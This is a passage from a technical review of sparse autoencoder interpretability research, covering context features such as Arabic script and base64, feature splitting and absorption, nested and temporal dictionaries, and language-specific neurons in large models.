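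Scripts are simpler because Unicode keeps Arabic characters in their own blocks. By Bayes' rule, the ratio reduces to $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)/P(\text{Arabic})$. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens, so a string of Arabic characters scores $\ln(1/0.0013) \approx 6.6$. Bricken and colleagues again assigned strings containing any other character a $10^{-10}$ probability of being Arabic, so these strings score about −16. At each position they used the highest score of any string ending there, since a feature may also respond to earlier tokens.

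The proxy for the Arabic feature detects the script rather than the language. The feature also fires on Farsi and Urdu, which use the same script, so "Arabic script" is a more accurate name.

### Which tokens activate the Arabic feature

Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises with activation strength, from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. Bricken and colleagues are less concerned about the weak activations because a feature's effect on the logits in this model is roughly proportional to its activation.

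The feature does not fire on every Arabic token. In a random sample, it missed five occurrences of the prefix "ال" ("the"), though a different Arabic feature fired on all five. (Other features respond to the separate bytes of Arabic characters.)

Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and the proxy was 0.74. This figure reflects both precision and recall. For a rare context and a feature that is simply on or off, it is approximately

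$$\sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$$

A precision of 0.81 and a correlation of 0.74 would imply a recall of about 0.68, so the feature would miss about a third of Arabic tokens. This estimate is rough because it treats the feature as either on or off, but its activation varies in strength.

### What the Arabic feature does to predictions

Bricken and colleagues then tested the feature's output in three ways. The autoencoder is trained only on MLP activations, not on the model's predictions, so these tests provide independent evidence.

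They started with logit weights, the dictionary equivalent of direct logit attribution. The feature had little effect on the logits of most tokens, but it strongly raised those of a small, separate group, which consisted of Arabic characters and the tokens that stand for the first byte of many Arabic characters.

Logit weights can exaggerate a feature's importance, because its effects may be too small to matter, or it may be active only where the rest of the model has already made the tokens it promotes very unlikely. To check, Bricken and colleagues ran the model up to the MLP layer, subtracted the feature's direction times its activation at every token, and let the model finish. In their examples, removing the feature made the Arabic tokens harder to predict. It also made a full stop easier to predict, which suggests that the feature pushes the model away from punctuation that other scripts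 also use.

Subtracting the feature disturbs the model less than replacing the whole layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction would, because a full replacement would also remove everything the dictionary does not capture. The 4,096-feature dictionary recovers only 79% of the loss reduction that the MLP layer provides.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the researchers also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, and pinned the feature at its highest observed value. The model would normally continue counting, but with the feature pinned it generated text that matched their interpretation of the feature. Quirke and colleagues did not report a test of this kind for L3N669.

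### Base64, Hebrew and DNA

Bricken and colleagues repeated most of these tests on the other three features. This table gives each feature's correlation with its proxy, what else activates the most similar neuron, and the correlation with the closest feature in a second model.

| Feature | Correlation with proxy | What else activates the most similar neuron | Correlation with second model |
|---|---|---|---|
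| Arabic script | 0.74 | Several other non-English languages | 0.91 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | Several other non-English languages | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | Code, HTML labels, parts of web addresses | 0.85 |
| DNA | 0.80 | Mostly text other than DNA | 0.92 |

The DNA proxy accepts only the letters A, C, G and T, and requires at least two tokens because a single token such as "CAT" can be an ordinary word. In all but two of the published examples where the feature and the proxy disagreed, the feature was correctly active. For example, the space in "TGG AGT" turns off the proxy but not the feature. The feature also fires on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", just before the sequence begins, where predicting DNA is useful. The correlation of 0.80 therefore probably understates how well the feature tracks DNA.

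The base64 proxy gives high scores to hexadecimal strings, which use only digits and the letters A to F, because all their characters are valid in base64 and they look unlike ordinary text. But the dictionary has a separate feature for hexadecimal. Bricken and colleagues believe this explains most of the low correlation of 0.38 between the proxy and the base64 feature.

If the feature fired on all base64 and nothing else, and the proxy flagged all base64 plus some lookalikes, then by the formula above, a correlation of 0.38 would mean that only about 14% of the flagged text was base64 ($0.38^2 \approx 0.14$). That is possible, because web pages and code contain many hexadecimal codes. But the feature also misses some base64, such as single digits, which activate another feature. Testing the feature against a proxy that excluded hexadecimal would show how much of the disagreement comes from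 the feature.

The logit weights for base64 are also less clear-cut than those for Arabic. Tokens of Arabic characters rarely occur in other text, but "fr" occurs both in base64 and as an abbreviation for French. The most base64-specific tokens still form a separate group, but many tokens fall between that group and the rest.

The Hebrew feature responds weakly to other languages with their own scripts. It also fires strongly on some spaces and punctuation marks that the proxy counts as non-Hebrew, though most of them seem to be inside Hebrew text. This is good evidence that the feature depends on earlier tokens rather than only recognising Hebrew characters, since a space looks the same in every language.

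### Why single neurons do not reveal these contexts

Bricken and colleagues searched the twenty examples that most strongly activated each neuron for Arabic script and found one neuron with a single Arabic text. Eighteen of its other examples were in English. A similar search for Hebrew found nothing.

No single neuron dominates the Arabic feature's direction either. Of its 512 coefficients, 27 are at least 0.1 in absolute value, and the three largest of these are negative. The feature therefore corresponds to lower activations in some neurons and higher activations in others.

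Neuron 489 matches the Arabic feature's activation more closely than any other neuron does. It responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Russian and Korean tokens are among those it raises most. It is also the best match for the Hebrew feature, with a correlation of only 0.1. The best match for the base64 feature has a correlation of 0.18.

Bricken and colleagues suggest that languages are natural to combine in a single neuron because they are nearly mutually exclusive. Two neurons can separate three languages. If one fires on Arabic and Russian and the other on Arabic and Korean, then Arabic activates both, Russian only the first, and Korean only the second.

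This is consistent with Gurnee and colleagues' view that context features are poor candidates for superposition, because their view concerns contexts that often occur together, such as French and legal text. A passage is rarely both Arabic and Korean, so one would expect a language to share neurons with other languages, and not with topics or document types. Neuron 489 fits this expectation, though one neuron is weak evidence.

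The search through strongest examples probably makes Arabic seem less visible than it is. If neuron 489 responded equally to all non-English text, and such text made up 5% of the data (an invented figure), Arabic would account for 2.6% of its activations. A list of twenty examples would then contain fewer than one Arabic text on average, even if the neuron fired on every Arabic token.

Features without a matching neuron are also common in much larger models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet. They compared a random sample of features with every neuron in the earlier layers, and 82% of the features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron.

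### Why German might have a neuron when Arabic does not

The difference comes partly from the tests. Quirke and colleagues picked L3N669 using a balanced test on German and English, while Bricken and colleagues compared each feature with neurons over a broad sample of the training data. Neuron 489 might separate Arabic from English well in a balanced test, because it does not respond to English.

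Two simple experiments would make the results comparable. One is to run a one-neuron probe for Arabic on the 512 neurons of the one-layer model. The other is to measure what share of L3N669's activations across the Pile come from German text.

If the difference survived those tests, the activation function might explain some of it. Among one-layer transformers, a SoLU model had a base64 neuron, while a ReLU model had only a spread-out base64 direction. However, the two models also differed in training data, and the evidence for the SoLU neuron came from the examples that activated it most strongly. Pythia 70M uses GELU, so its German neuron must have formed without any special pressure to align with a feature.

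Some features seem to line up with single neurons. Neel Nanda repeated part of Bricken and colleagues' work using a one-layer GELU model, and they published his summary with their paper. About 4% of his dictionary features were well explained by one neuron and another 4% by two to ten neurons, while the other 92% were spread over many. If a few features in every model line up with a neuron, the German feature may be one of them in Pythia 70M.

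Context neurons do not seem to need a deep model, since Gibson found many in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. That layer, however, has six times as many neurons as the one-layer model. A context's frequency probably matters too, because a neuron for a common context lowers the loss on many tokens. But frequency can't be the whole explanation, since base64 had a neuron in one model and not in the other.

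Bricken and colleagues mention that their smallest dictionary for the one-layer model, with 512 features, has a German feature and a French feature, but they do not compare either with neurons. It would help to know which neuron is closest to the German feature.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as dictionary features for tracing how a model produces an output. This is compatible with the Arabic result, because a small set of neurons might account for a prediction on an Arabic text even if each of them also responds to Russian or Korean.

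### Do the same features appear in other models?

To test whether the features were accidents of one training run, Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer transformer on the same data from a different random start, and trained a new dictionary on its activations. For each feature in the first dictionary, they found the feature in the second whose activations over 41 million tokens had the highest correlation with it.

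All four context features had a close match in the second model, with correlations from 0.85 to 0.92. The second model's Arabic feature was slightly more specific at low activations. These four features were chosen because they were easy to analyse, but typical features also matched fairly well, with a median correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

The features' effects on the logits were less similar, with a correlation of only 0.23 between the logit weights of the two Arabic features. Both features raise the logits of Arabic tokens, but these are a small part of the vocabulary, and the small weights on all the other tokens look like random noise. Bricken and colleagues suspect that this noise is interference from other features.

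A more extreme case is "pone", an abbreviation of the journal name PLOS ONE that appears in citations such as "@pone.0082392". Each model has a feature that fires on "pone" and predicts the full stop. The two features' activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights are negatively correlated. The full stop is the only token with a large weight in both models. The features' effects on other tokens hardly matter, because other parts of each model have already made those tokens implausible.

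To measure how well features agreed in their predictions, Bricken and colleagues multiplied each feature's activation by its logit weight for the token that came next. By this measure, features that were active in the same places also tended to help predict the same tokens.

The second model had the same design and training data, so this is a weak test of whether features recur. The base64 neuron in the SoLU model is stronger evidence that they do, because that model's activation function and training data were different. The SoLU model also had neurons for hexadecimal and for text in capitals, and both have counterparts in the 512-feature dictionary.

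Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement in a larger model. They trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random start, and the dictionaries shared just 30% of their features. ReLU autoencoders with the sparsity penalty that Bricken and colleagues used were more consistent across random starts than a newer type that keeps a fixed number of features active. Broad contexts such as Arabic script may be easier to find repeatedly than narrow features, but the 30% figure does not show which kinds of feature recurred.

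### A control with random weights

A dictionary can also find patterns that come from the text rather than from anything the model learned. Arabic tokens differ from English tokens before the model processes them, and some of that difference would remain even in a network with random weights.

To see how much, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of the trained transformer, which kept the same numbers in each matrix but destroyed its structure. They then trained a dictionary on the shuffled model. Many of its features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on subsets of recognisable contexts, such as code or LaTeX (a typesetting language), that the researchers couldn't make sense of.

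Automated scoring was misleading. Anthropic's language model Claude wrote an explanation of each feature from example texts, then used it to predict the feature's activation on new text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The shuffled model's features had a higher median score than the real model's, because a feature that always fires on the same token is easy to explain.

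When Claude instead had to judge from the explanation which tokens a feature would make more likely, the median accuracy was 74% for the real features, 53% for neurons and 50%, the same as guessing, for the shuffled model's features. A person rating the features without knowing where they came from also preferred the real ones.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) extended the control to Pythia models of many sizes and several ways of randomising the weights. In many settings, the dictionaries for random models scored about as well as those for trained models on automated explanations, and rebuilt the activations about as accurately. An appendix to *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared dictionaries for a trained and a randomised Pythia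 70M and found only a small overlap, which may reflect simple features of the text such as single tokens.

These results weaken any claim based only on which texts activate a feature. This problem is worse for the Arabic and Hebrew features than for the DNA feature, because the current token usually reveals the script. A random network might therefore also produce a rough Arabic feature, but that feature would not consistently raise the probability of Arabic tokens. This makes the output tests better evidence that the trained model uses the feature.

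### No later layer to gate

In a one-layer transformer, the MLP's output affects the logits only directly, so a feature's logit weights describe its effect almost completely, apart from the rescaling before the unembedding. This makes the Arabic feature easier to test than L3N669.

It also means that the Arabic feature cannot gate an n-gram unit in a later layer, because the model has only one layer. A feature for German and a feature for " die in" could only add their contributions to the logit of " der", so the interaction term would be zero. To complete a trigram only in German, a one-layer model's neurons must combine the language with the last two tokens within that layer. The results for these four features therefore neither support nor contradict the gating that Quirke and colleagues describe.

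One of these features can affect another only through the text that the model generates. The base64 feature in the smallest dictionary makes tokens such as "Qg" and "zA" more likely. If the model picks one of them, the feature fires again on the next step, and the string continues. This loop doesn't occur when the model is only predicting the next token of an existing text.

### Code and encoding features in larger models

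Later dictionaries contain similar features, though researchers have rarely tested them as thoroughly. Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet for basic elements of program syntax. The features they picked for firing on Python also fired to some extent on Java, a related language, but not on Haskell, which is very different. The features seem to cover a family of programming languages, much as some French features also respond to Spanish.

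Another feature in the same model responds to errors in code. It fired on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on typing errors in English prose. When Templeton and colleagues pinned the feature at a high value on correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they pinned it at a strongly negative value on code with a bug, the model predicted the result the code would have given without the bug. The feature's response to a spelling mistake depends on whether the text is code, but it is not a context feature because it is inactive on most code.

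Templeton and colleagues also measured how common a concept must be to get its own feature. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the chance of having a feature passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of features that are ever active. If contexts follow the same rule, a dictionary with about ten thousand such features should be large enough to have one for a context that covers one token in ten thousand.

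Base64 seems to be about that common. Neuronpedia lists a feature in Meta's chat model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that is active on 0.013% of tokens, or about one in 7,700. Its automatic description is long runs of base64 characters, such as those in files that store encryption keys. But the tokens whose logits the feature raises most include " htmlentities", "_direction" and " freezes", none of which looks like base64. Logit weights are much less informative here than in a one-layer model, because the feature is in layer 11 of 32 and most of its effect may pass through later layers. Neuronpedia shows no activating texts for the feature, so the description is hard to check.

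Base64 also remains hard to separate from its lookalikes. Neuronpedia gives two automatic descriptions, from different language models, for one feature in Google's Gemma 3 12B. One is "base64 encoding", and the other is long identifiers that mix letters and digits, such as hashes and transaction numbers. Many hashes are hexadecimal, so both descriptions would fit many of the same texts. To decide between them, one could measure the feature's activation on random base64 and on random hexadecimal strings of the same length.

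## How one context feature splits into many token-specific ones

In the dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues trained, larger ones have more base64 features. The smallest, with 512 features, has one base64 feature, which seems to fire on every base64 token. The dictionary with 4,096 features has three, which together cover about the same tokens, and the one with 16,384 has many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

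### Letters, digits and encoded text

In the dictionary with 4,096 features, the base64 feature discussed in the previous section fires mainly on letters, and another fires mainly on single digits. Both make largely the same next tokens more likely, but the digit feature raises the probability of further digits much less.

Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer. Suppose byte pair encoding has reduced the base64 characters "Bq89mp" to the pieces "Bq", "8", "9" and "mp". It would then merge "8" and "9", because "89" is in the vocabulary, and the model would receive "Bq", "89", "mp". So when "8" appears as a token by itself, the next token can't be a single digit.

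This is useful information even in a random string. Ten of the 64 base64 characters are digits, so the next character is a digit about 16% of the time. After a lone digit this falls to nearly zero, and the probability of each other character rises from 1/64 to about 1/54. That lowers the loss by $\ln(64/54) \approx 0.17$ on each token that follows a lone digit. (The next token could still begin with a digit if the tokenizer had already merged that digit with the letter after it.)

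The remaining feature followed no obvious rule until Bricken and colleagues noticed that it responded particularly to the token "ICAgICAg". Base64 takes three bytes at a time, or 24 bits, and writes them as four characters of six bits each. A space is the byte 00100000. Three spaces, regrouped into sixes, are

$$001000 \quad 000010 \quad 000000 \quad 100000$$

or 8, 2, 0 and 32, which base64 writes as I, C, A and g. "ICAgICAg" is therefore six spaces in a row, as one might find in indented text. This suggested that the feature responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text in ASCII, the standard code for English letters and punctuation.

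To check, they decoded the examples that most strongly activated each feature. Base64 decodes only in groups of four characters, and an excerpt may begin mid-group, so they picked the substrings that gave the most printable characters. The examples for this feature contained readable ASCII, while none of the top examples for the letter and digit features did. The paper does not report this check for weaker activations.

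The distinction could help prediction because every ASCII byte begins with a 0. Three of the 24 bits in each four-character group are therefore known in advance, and the first character must be a capital letter or one of a to f. An ideal predictor could use this to reduce the loss by at least $3 \ln 2 \approx 2.1$ nats per group, though a one-layer model probably captures only part of that. A probe would have missed the feature unless a researcher had thought to label base64 strings by what they encode.

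### Characters that take two tokens

Other features divide a script by a token's position within a character. The tokenizer splits the Arabic letter "ث" into two tokens, the hexadecimal bytes D8 and AB. The main Arabic feature fires only on the last token of a split character, while another feature fires on the first. Similarly, a Hebrew feature fires on D7, the first byte of most Hebrew characters, and predicts the byte that completes the character. This may partly explain why the main Hebrew feature misses some Hebrew tokens.

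Each Tamil character takes three bytes, usually split into two tokens. The letter "ண", for example, becomes E0 AE followed by A3. The first token narrows the choice to a block of 64 characters, and the second specifies which one. Bricken and colleagues found separate features for these two kinds of token, and these features activate alternately as the model reads or writes Tamil.

Chinese is more complicated, because common characters have their own tokens and others are split into pieces. One feature fires on whole characters and on the last pieces of split ones, while another fires on first pieces. Whole characters and last pieces have very different bytes, but a whole character or a first piece can follow either. The features therefore group tokens by what can come next.

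The 512-feature dictionary already has this separation for Tamil and Chinese, but it still has a single feature for base64. This is likely because the predictions after the first and last pieces of a character differ almost completely, whereas the predictions after base64 letters and digits are nearly the same. Features with similar effects also tend to have similar directions, so a small dictionary loses little by covering them with one feature.

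The main Arabic feature's misses on "ال" ("al-", meaning "the") are different because this token contains whole characters, not part of one. A separate Arabic feature fires on it and resembles a much larger group of features for common words.

### "The" in mathematics

A token-in-context feature fires on a particular token only in a particular kind of text. In the 512-feature dictionary, one such feature fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical writing. It also fires on words such as "special" and "this", which noun phrases can follow as well. In larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found versions for individual subjects:

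| Kind of text | Dictionary size | Words the feature makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics in general | 512 | denominator, remainder, theorem |
| Machine learning | 16,384 | dataset, classifier |
| Abstract algebra and topology | 16,384 | quotient, subgroup |
| Gravitation and field theory | 16,384 | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

In one of the larger dictionaries, over a hundred features respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. Similar families exist for "a", "of" and punctuation marks.

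Token-in-context features can also come from splitting a single-token feature. The smallest dictionary has features that fire on every occurrence of one token, such as " P" at the start of a word. These features seemed odd at first, because a model can learn what usually follows a token without using its MLP layer. In a larger dictionary, the " P" feature splits into many features, each for a different context and with different predictions. A dictionary too small to represent every combination of token and context seems to average over either the tokens or the contexts.

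Bricken and colleagues linked features from different dictionaries when their activations were similar on the tokens where either one fired. Some features at one dictionary size split at the next, and some merged with parts of others, so the splits do not form a neat tree.

### One unit per combination, or two signals added together

A model can store what follows "the" in physics text in two ways. A local code has one unit for each combination of token and context. A compositional code has one unit for "the" and another for physics, and uses them together. Anthropic illustrates the difference in an essay on distributed representations, using coloured shapes, an example from Thorpe (1989). A red triangle can have its own unit, or it can activate a unit for red and a unit for triangles.

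With 100 contexts and 1,000 common tokens, the compositional code needs $100 + 1{,}000 = 1{,}100$ units, while the local code needs $100 \times 1{,}000 = 100{,}000$. The model that Bricken and colleagues studied has 512 neurons, so either code would require superposition, but the local code would require much more of it.

The local code can make sharper predictions. Suppose the logit of "Lagrangian" should rise by 4 after "the" in physics and by nothing elsewhere. If the compositional code divides the 4 equally between its two signals and adds them, the result is:

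| Current token and text | Two signals added | One unit for the combination |
|---|---|---|
| "the" in physics | 4 | 4 |
| "is" in physics | 2 | 0 |
| "the" in a recipe | 2 | 0 |
| "is" in a recipe | 0 | 0 |

The two unwanted boosts add up to 4 no matter how the code divides the 4. A one-layer model has no later layer to correct this, but in a deeper model a later neuron could combine the two signals, as some neurons in Pythia 70M seem to do with German and an n-gram. The unwanted boosts may not matter much, though. If, in a recipe, "Lagrangian" has a probability of one in a million, a boost of 2 raises it to only about seven in a million.

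A model could add token and context signals for most combinations and devote extra units to the few where the sum predicts badly, such as "die" in German and English. For feature splitting, the question is whether the hundred features for "the" are units of this kind in the model.

### Does the dictionary create the split?

The dictionary's sparsity penalty could produce the same features even if the model stored tokens and contexts separately. Suppose the model represents "the" and physics as two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. A dictionary with one feature for each has a penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$. A single feature pointing halfway between them can reconstruct their sum exactly with a strength of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. This lowers the penalty by 29%, so training will favor the combined feature if the dictionary has room for it.

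Bricken and colleagues recognise this possibility, but they think the model itself also uses a local code to some extent, because it could then make sharper predictions.

The output weights of the split features fit their view but don't settle the question. If a dictionary feature is the sum of a "the" feature and a physics feature, its output weights are the sum of theirs, so its top tokens will be words that are common both after "the" and in physics, such as "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". The base64 digit feature's output weights could also come from adding a general signal for lone digits to a general signal for base64, since a lone digit isn't followed by another lone digit in any kind of text.

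A more direct test would compare the MLP activations themselves. Let $\bar x$ be the average activation vector in each of four cases, and compute

$$\bar x_{\text{the, physics}} - \bar x_{\text{is, physics}} - \bar x_{\text{the, recipes}} + \bar x_{\text{is, recipes}}$$

This difference is close to zero if the model only adds a token signal and a context signal. It is not zero if the model has a signal specific to "the" in physics, and its size measures how much of the split comes from the model.

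Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, instead trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. They found that features often decompose into combinations of features from a smaller dictionary. In a similar earlier experiment, a feature for Einstein broke down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

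Larger dictionaries also contain new features. When Leask and colleagues inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, some carried information that the smaller one lacked. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet show both splitting and new features. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in the dictionary with about 1 million features, two in the one with 4 million and eleven in the one with 34 million. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features nearby, with no counterpart in the smallest.

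No dictionary size gives the definitive list of features, so Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the size to suit the task. A small dictionary is probably more convenient for checking whether a model detects German at all.

### Features with gaps

Splitting causes little trouble when a feature divides along a clear line, such as capital and small letters. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a more misleading result, called feature absorption. A general feature stays in the dictionary but stops firing on particular tokens, because more specific features have taken over its role there.

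The main example is from a dictionary with about 16,000 features for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One feature seems to mean "starts with S" and identifies such words with an F1 of 0.81, but it does not fire on " short", where a feature for the word "short" fires instead. The "short" feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a probe for words starting with S, about a fifth of the main feature's similarity. But it is about five times as active on " short" as the main feature is on other S-words, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" signal. Ablating the "short" feature made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter. When the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the feature, ablating it had no significant effect.

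The sparsity penalty explains this. Every "short" starts with S, so a dictionary can encode the first letter in its "short" feature and activate one feature instead of two. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one could occur only together with another, the learned version of the more general feature did not activate when the specific one was active.

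Languages and their common words have the same structure, since "der" occurs almost only in German. A German feature could therefore fire on most German tokens but skip "der" and "und", which have features of their own. The gap in the main Arabic feature at "ال" fits this description, although Bricken and colleagues found it before absorption was named. To help confirm that this is absorption, one could measure whether the direction of the feature for "ال" includes part of the main Arabic direction, and whether that part, rather than the rest of the feature, raises the probability of Arabic tokens.

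Such gaps would affect the experiments in earlier sections. A researcher who reads only the texts that activate a German feature would miss the German tokens it skips. Ablating the feature would also leave the language signal in place on those tokens, so the rise in loss would understate how much the model uses that signal. Neurons like L3N669 in Pythia don't have this problem, because they were not learned under a sparsity penalty.

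Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably misses some cases, because it counts only those where a single feature dominates the absorption and the main feature is completely inactive. They tested only first-letter features, so the rate for language features is unknown.

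A later result helps explain why context features are vulnerable. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a family of related features of which $k$ are active at once. Suppose each consists of a shared family direction plus a part of its own with size $\alpha$, and that every active dictionary feature costs $\lambda$. Using $k$ separate features costs $k\lambda$ and leaves no error. Using one shared feature costs $\lambda$ and leaves a squared error of $k\alpha^2$, if the individual parts are perpendicular. The shared feature is cheaper when

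$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

This is the boundary that Zhang and colleagues report. In synthetic data, it predicted where the change happens to within 15% in all 30 settings they tested. (They use "absorption" for the collapse into the shared feature, which is nearly the opposite of Chanin and colleagues' usage.)

With $k = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the boundary is at $\lambda = 0.5$. As $k$ approaches 1, the boundary goes to infinity. Each position in a text has only one current token, so only one of "der in German", "und in German" and the rest can be active at a time. If the formula applies to these families, separate token-in-context features always give a lower loss than a feature for German alone. A pure German feature would then survive mainly if the dictionary lacked room for the separate ones.

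### Nested dictionaries

One remedy is to reserve part of a large dictionary for general features. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained five dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The first 2,048 features must rebuild the activations by themselves, then the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. The loss is the sum of the errors at each size:

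$$\sum_{m} \Big\| x - b_d - \sum_{i \le m} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\|^2$$

Using one of the first 2,048 features for "der in German" would leave other German tokens badly reconstructed, so training favours general features in that group. If a later feature took over the German signal on "der", the first group would still have to reconstruct that token without the later feature, so training encourages the general German feature to keep firing on it.

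With an average of 40 active features per token, the nested dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, compared with 0.49 for a standard dictionary of the same kind without nesting. It needed an average of one feature per letter, while the standard dictionary needed three. The nested dictionary was slightly less accurate (its reconstruction explained 70% of the variance rather than 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

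The researchers also tested how well a few features could classify texts by profession, sentiment, language, programming language and news topic. Nested dictionaries consistently beat the standard one on average across these tasks. The improvement therefore extends beyond spelling, but the average doesn't show how much language classification improved.

Nesting does not reveal which code the model uses, because it builds in the assumption that general features come first. Even if a model had a separate unit for "the" in physics, a nested dictionary would tend to represent it as a feature for "the" or for physics, plus a correction. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nesting also does not guarantee that valuable features recur across training runs or levels of sparsity.

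### Dictionaries that separate context from tokens

The language of a text usually stays the same from one token to the next, while the token itself changes. Standard autoencoders don't use this, because they treat every activation vector as a separate example. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue that this amounts to assuming that concepts at different positions are independent, and that this assumption conflicts with how language models represent text. They propose splitting each activation into a part predictable from the context and a part that is new.

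Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training objective instead. They reserved 20% of about 16,000 features for slowly changing properties and left the rest to capture whatever those missed. Let $z_t$ be the strengths of the slow features at position $t$, and let $s$ be the cosine similarity between two such vectors. For each passage in a batch, training adds a loss of the form

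$$-\ln \frac{e^{s(z_t,\, z_{t-1})}}{\sum_{j} e^{s(z_t,\, z^{(j)}_{t-1})}}$$

where $j$ runs over all the passages in the batch, including the passage itself. The loss is low when neighbouring tokens have similar slow features and tokens from other passages do not. Without the comparison to other passages, the slow features could satisfy the objective by staying constant everywhere.

They trained these dictionaries on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Probes on them were better than probes on nested and standard dictionaries at identifying a question's subject and which question a token came from, and about as good at identifying parts of speech. Their reconstructions were only slightly worse, explaining 94% of the variance in Pythia-160M compared with 95% for the other two types.

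When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a randomly chosen earlier one instead of its neighbour, accuracy at identifying the source question rose by 0.11, and accuracy on parts of speech fell by 0.10. What looks like a context feature therefore depends partly on the time scale the researcher chooses. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead learns a separate time scale for each feature. It also finds that features in standard dictionaries stay active longer in natural text than in shuffled text, so these dictionaries already pick up some context without being trained to.

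Bhalla and colleagues also joined unrelated texts and plotted the most active slow features. Most switched on or off near the joins, but some kept firing into the next text. The researchers suggest that the model retains information about the earlier passage. Detecting context by averaging over recent tokens, as GPT-2 Small's first layer does, would have this effect, because tokens from the old text stay in the average for a while.

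Two later papers question how well this approach works. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) points out that concept features often fire at scattered positions, so requiring smoothness could exclude some of them. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) argues that temporal dictionaries still favour surface features because they must reconstruct every token's activations. Scattered firing is less of a concern for a language, which is present on nearly every token of a passage. A good test would be to train temporal dictionaries of increasing size on a multilingual model and see whether the slow part keeps one German feature that also fires on "der" and "und".

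## Language and domain features in larger models

Most of what researchers know about contextual n-grams comes from Pythia 70M. Widely used models are far larger, and a single context neuron seems to matter much less in them. The main evidence is that when Gurnee and colleagues ablated French neurons, the loss on French text rose by 8% in Pythia 70M but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter version.

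### Why one neuron matters less

The two figures differ by a factor of 40, and the larger model has 43 times as many neurons. The drop would be roughly this large if both models spread the tracking of French evenly over the same fraction of their neurons. The match may be a coincidence, since it rests on only two models, which start from different losses.

Gurnee and colleagues describe two ways features change as models grow. First, larger models gain dedicated neurons for features that smaller models lack or spread over many neurons. This fits the quantization model of scaling, in which a model learns features roughly in order of how much they lower the loss, so a larger model learns more of them. Second, larger models split features. A small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and capitals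 used for shouting online.

They looked for both changes in seven Pythia models, using probes on between 1 and 256 neurons. In larger models, the probes needed fewer neurons to identify programming languages and facts about people, as one would expect if those features were gaining their own neurons. Results for parts of speech and compound words changed little with model size. For some very simple text properties, probes limited to a few neurons worked best on the smallest models, which fits splitting.

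Splitting can make a model look worse at tracking a language than it is. Suppose a large model has one neuron for French speeches and another for French web pages, and the test contains equal amounts of each. Each neuron alone has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67, while a probe that uses both can score 1. Superposition would produce a similar pattern, so probe scores alone are not enough to tell whether splitting or superposition is responsible.

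Neither change easily explains the whole drop from 8% to 0.2%. New neurons for other features would not make the French neuron less important, and splitting French in two would only halve its effect. A drop this large would require about 40 narrow French neurons, or fewer if they partly duplicate one another, so that removing one has little effect. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that sparse probing can miss important neurons if they are redundant, because it selects the smallest set that works. Ablating many candidates together avoids this problem.

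### Thousands of neurons for each language

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) introduced LAPE, the entropy measure that Verma and colleagues and others later used, in *Language-Specific Neurons*. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages through several models, including three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, and recorded the fraction of tokens on which each neuron was active. They kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. Of these, they classed a neuron as specific to a language if it was active on more than a threshold share of that language's tokens. The threshold was 51.5% in the 70-billion-parameter model.

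This method identified about 23,000 of that model's 2.29 million neurons as language-specific. English had 836, and each of the other six languages had between 4,980 and 6,154. These counts add up to about 34,500, so each identified neuron belongs to 1.5 languages on average. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a neuron can count as language-specific under this method even if several languages share it.

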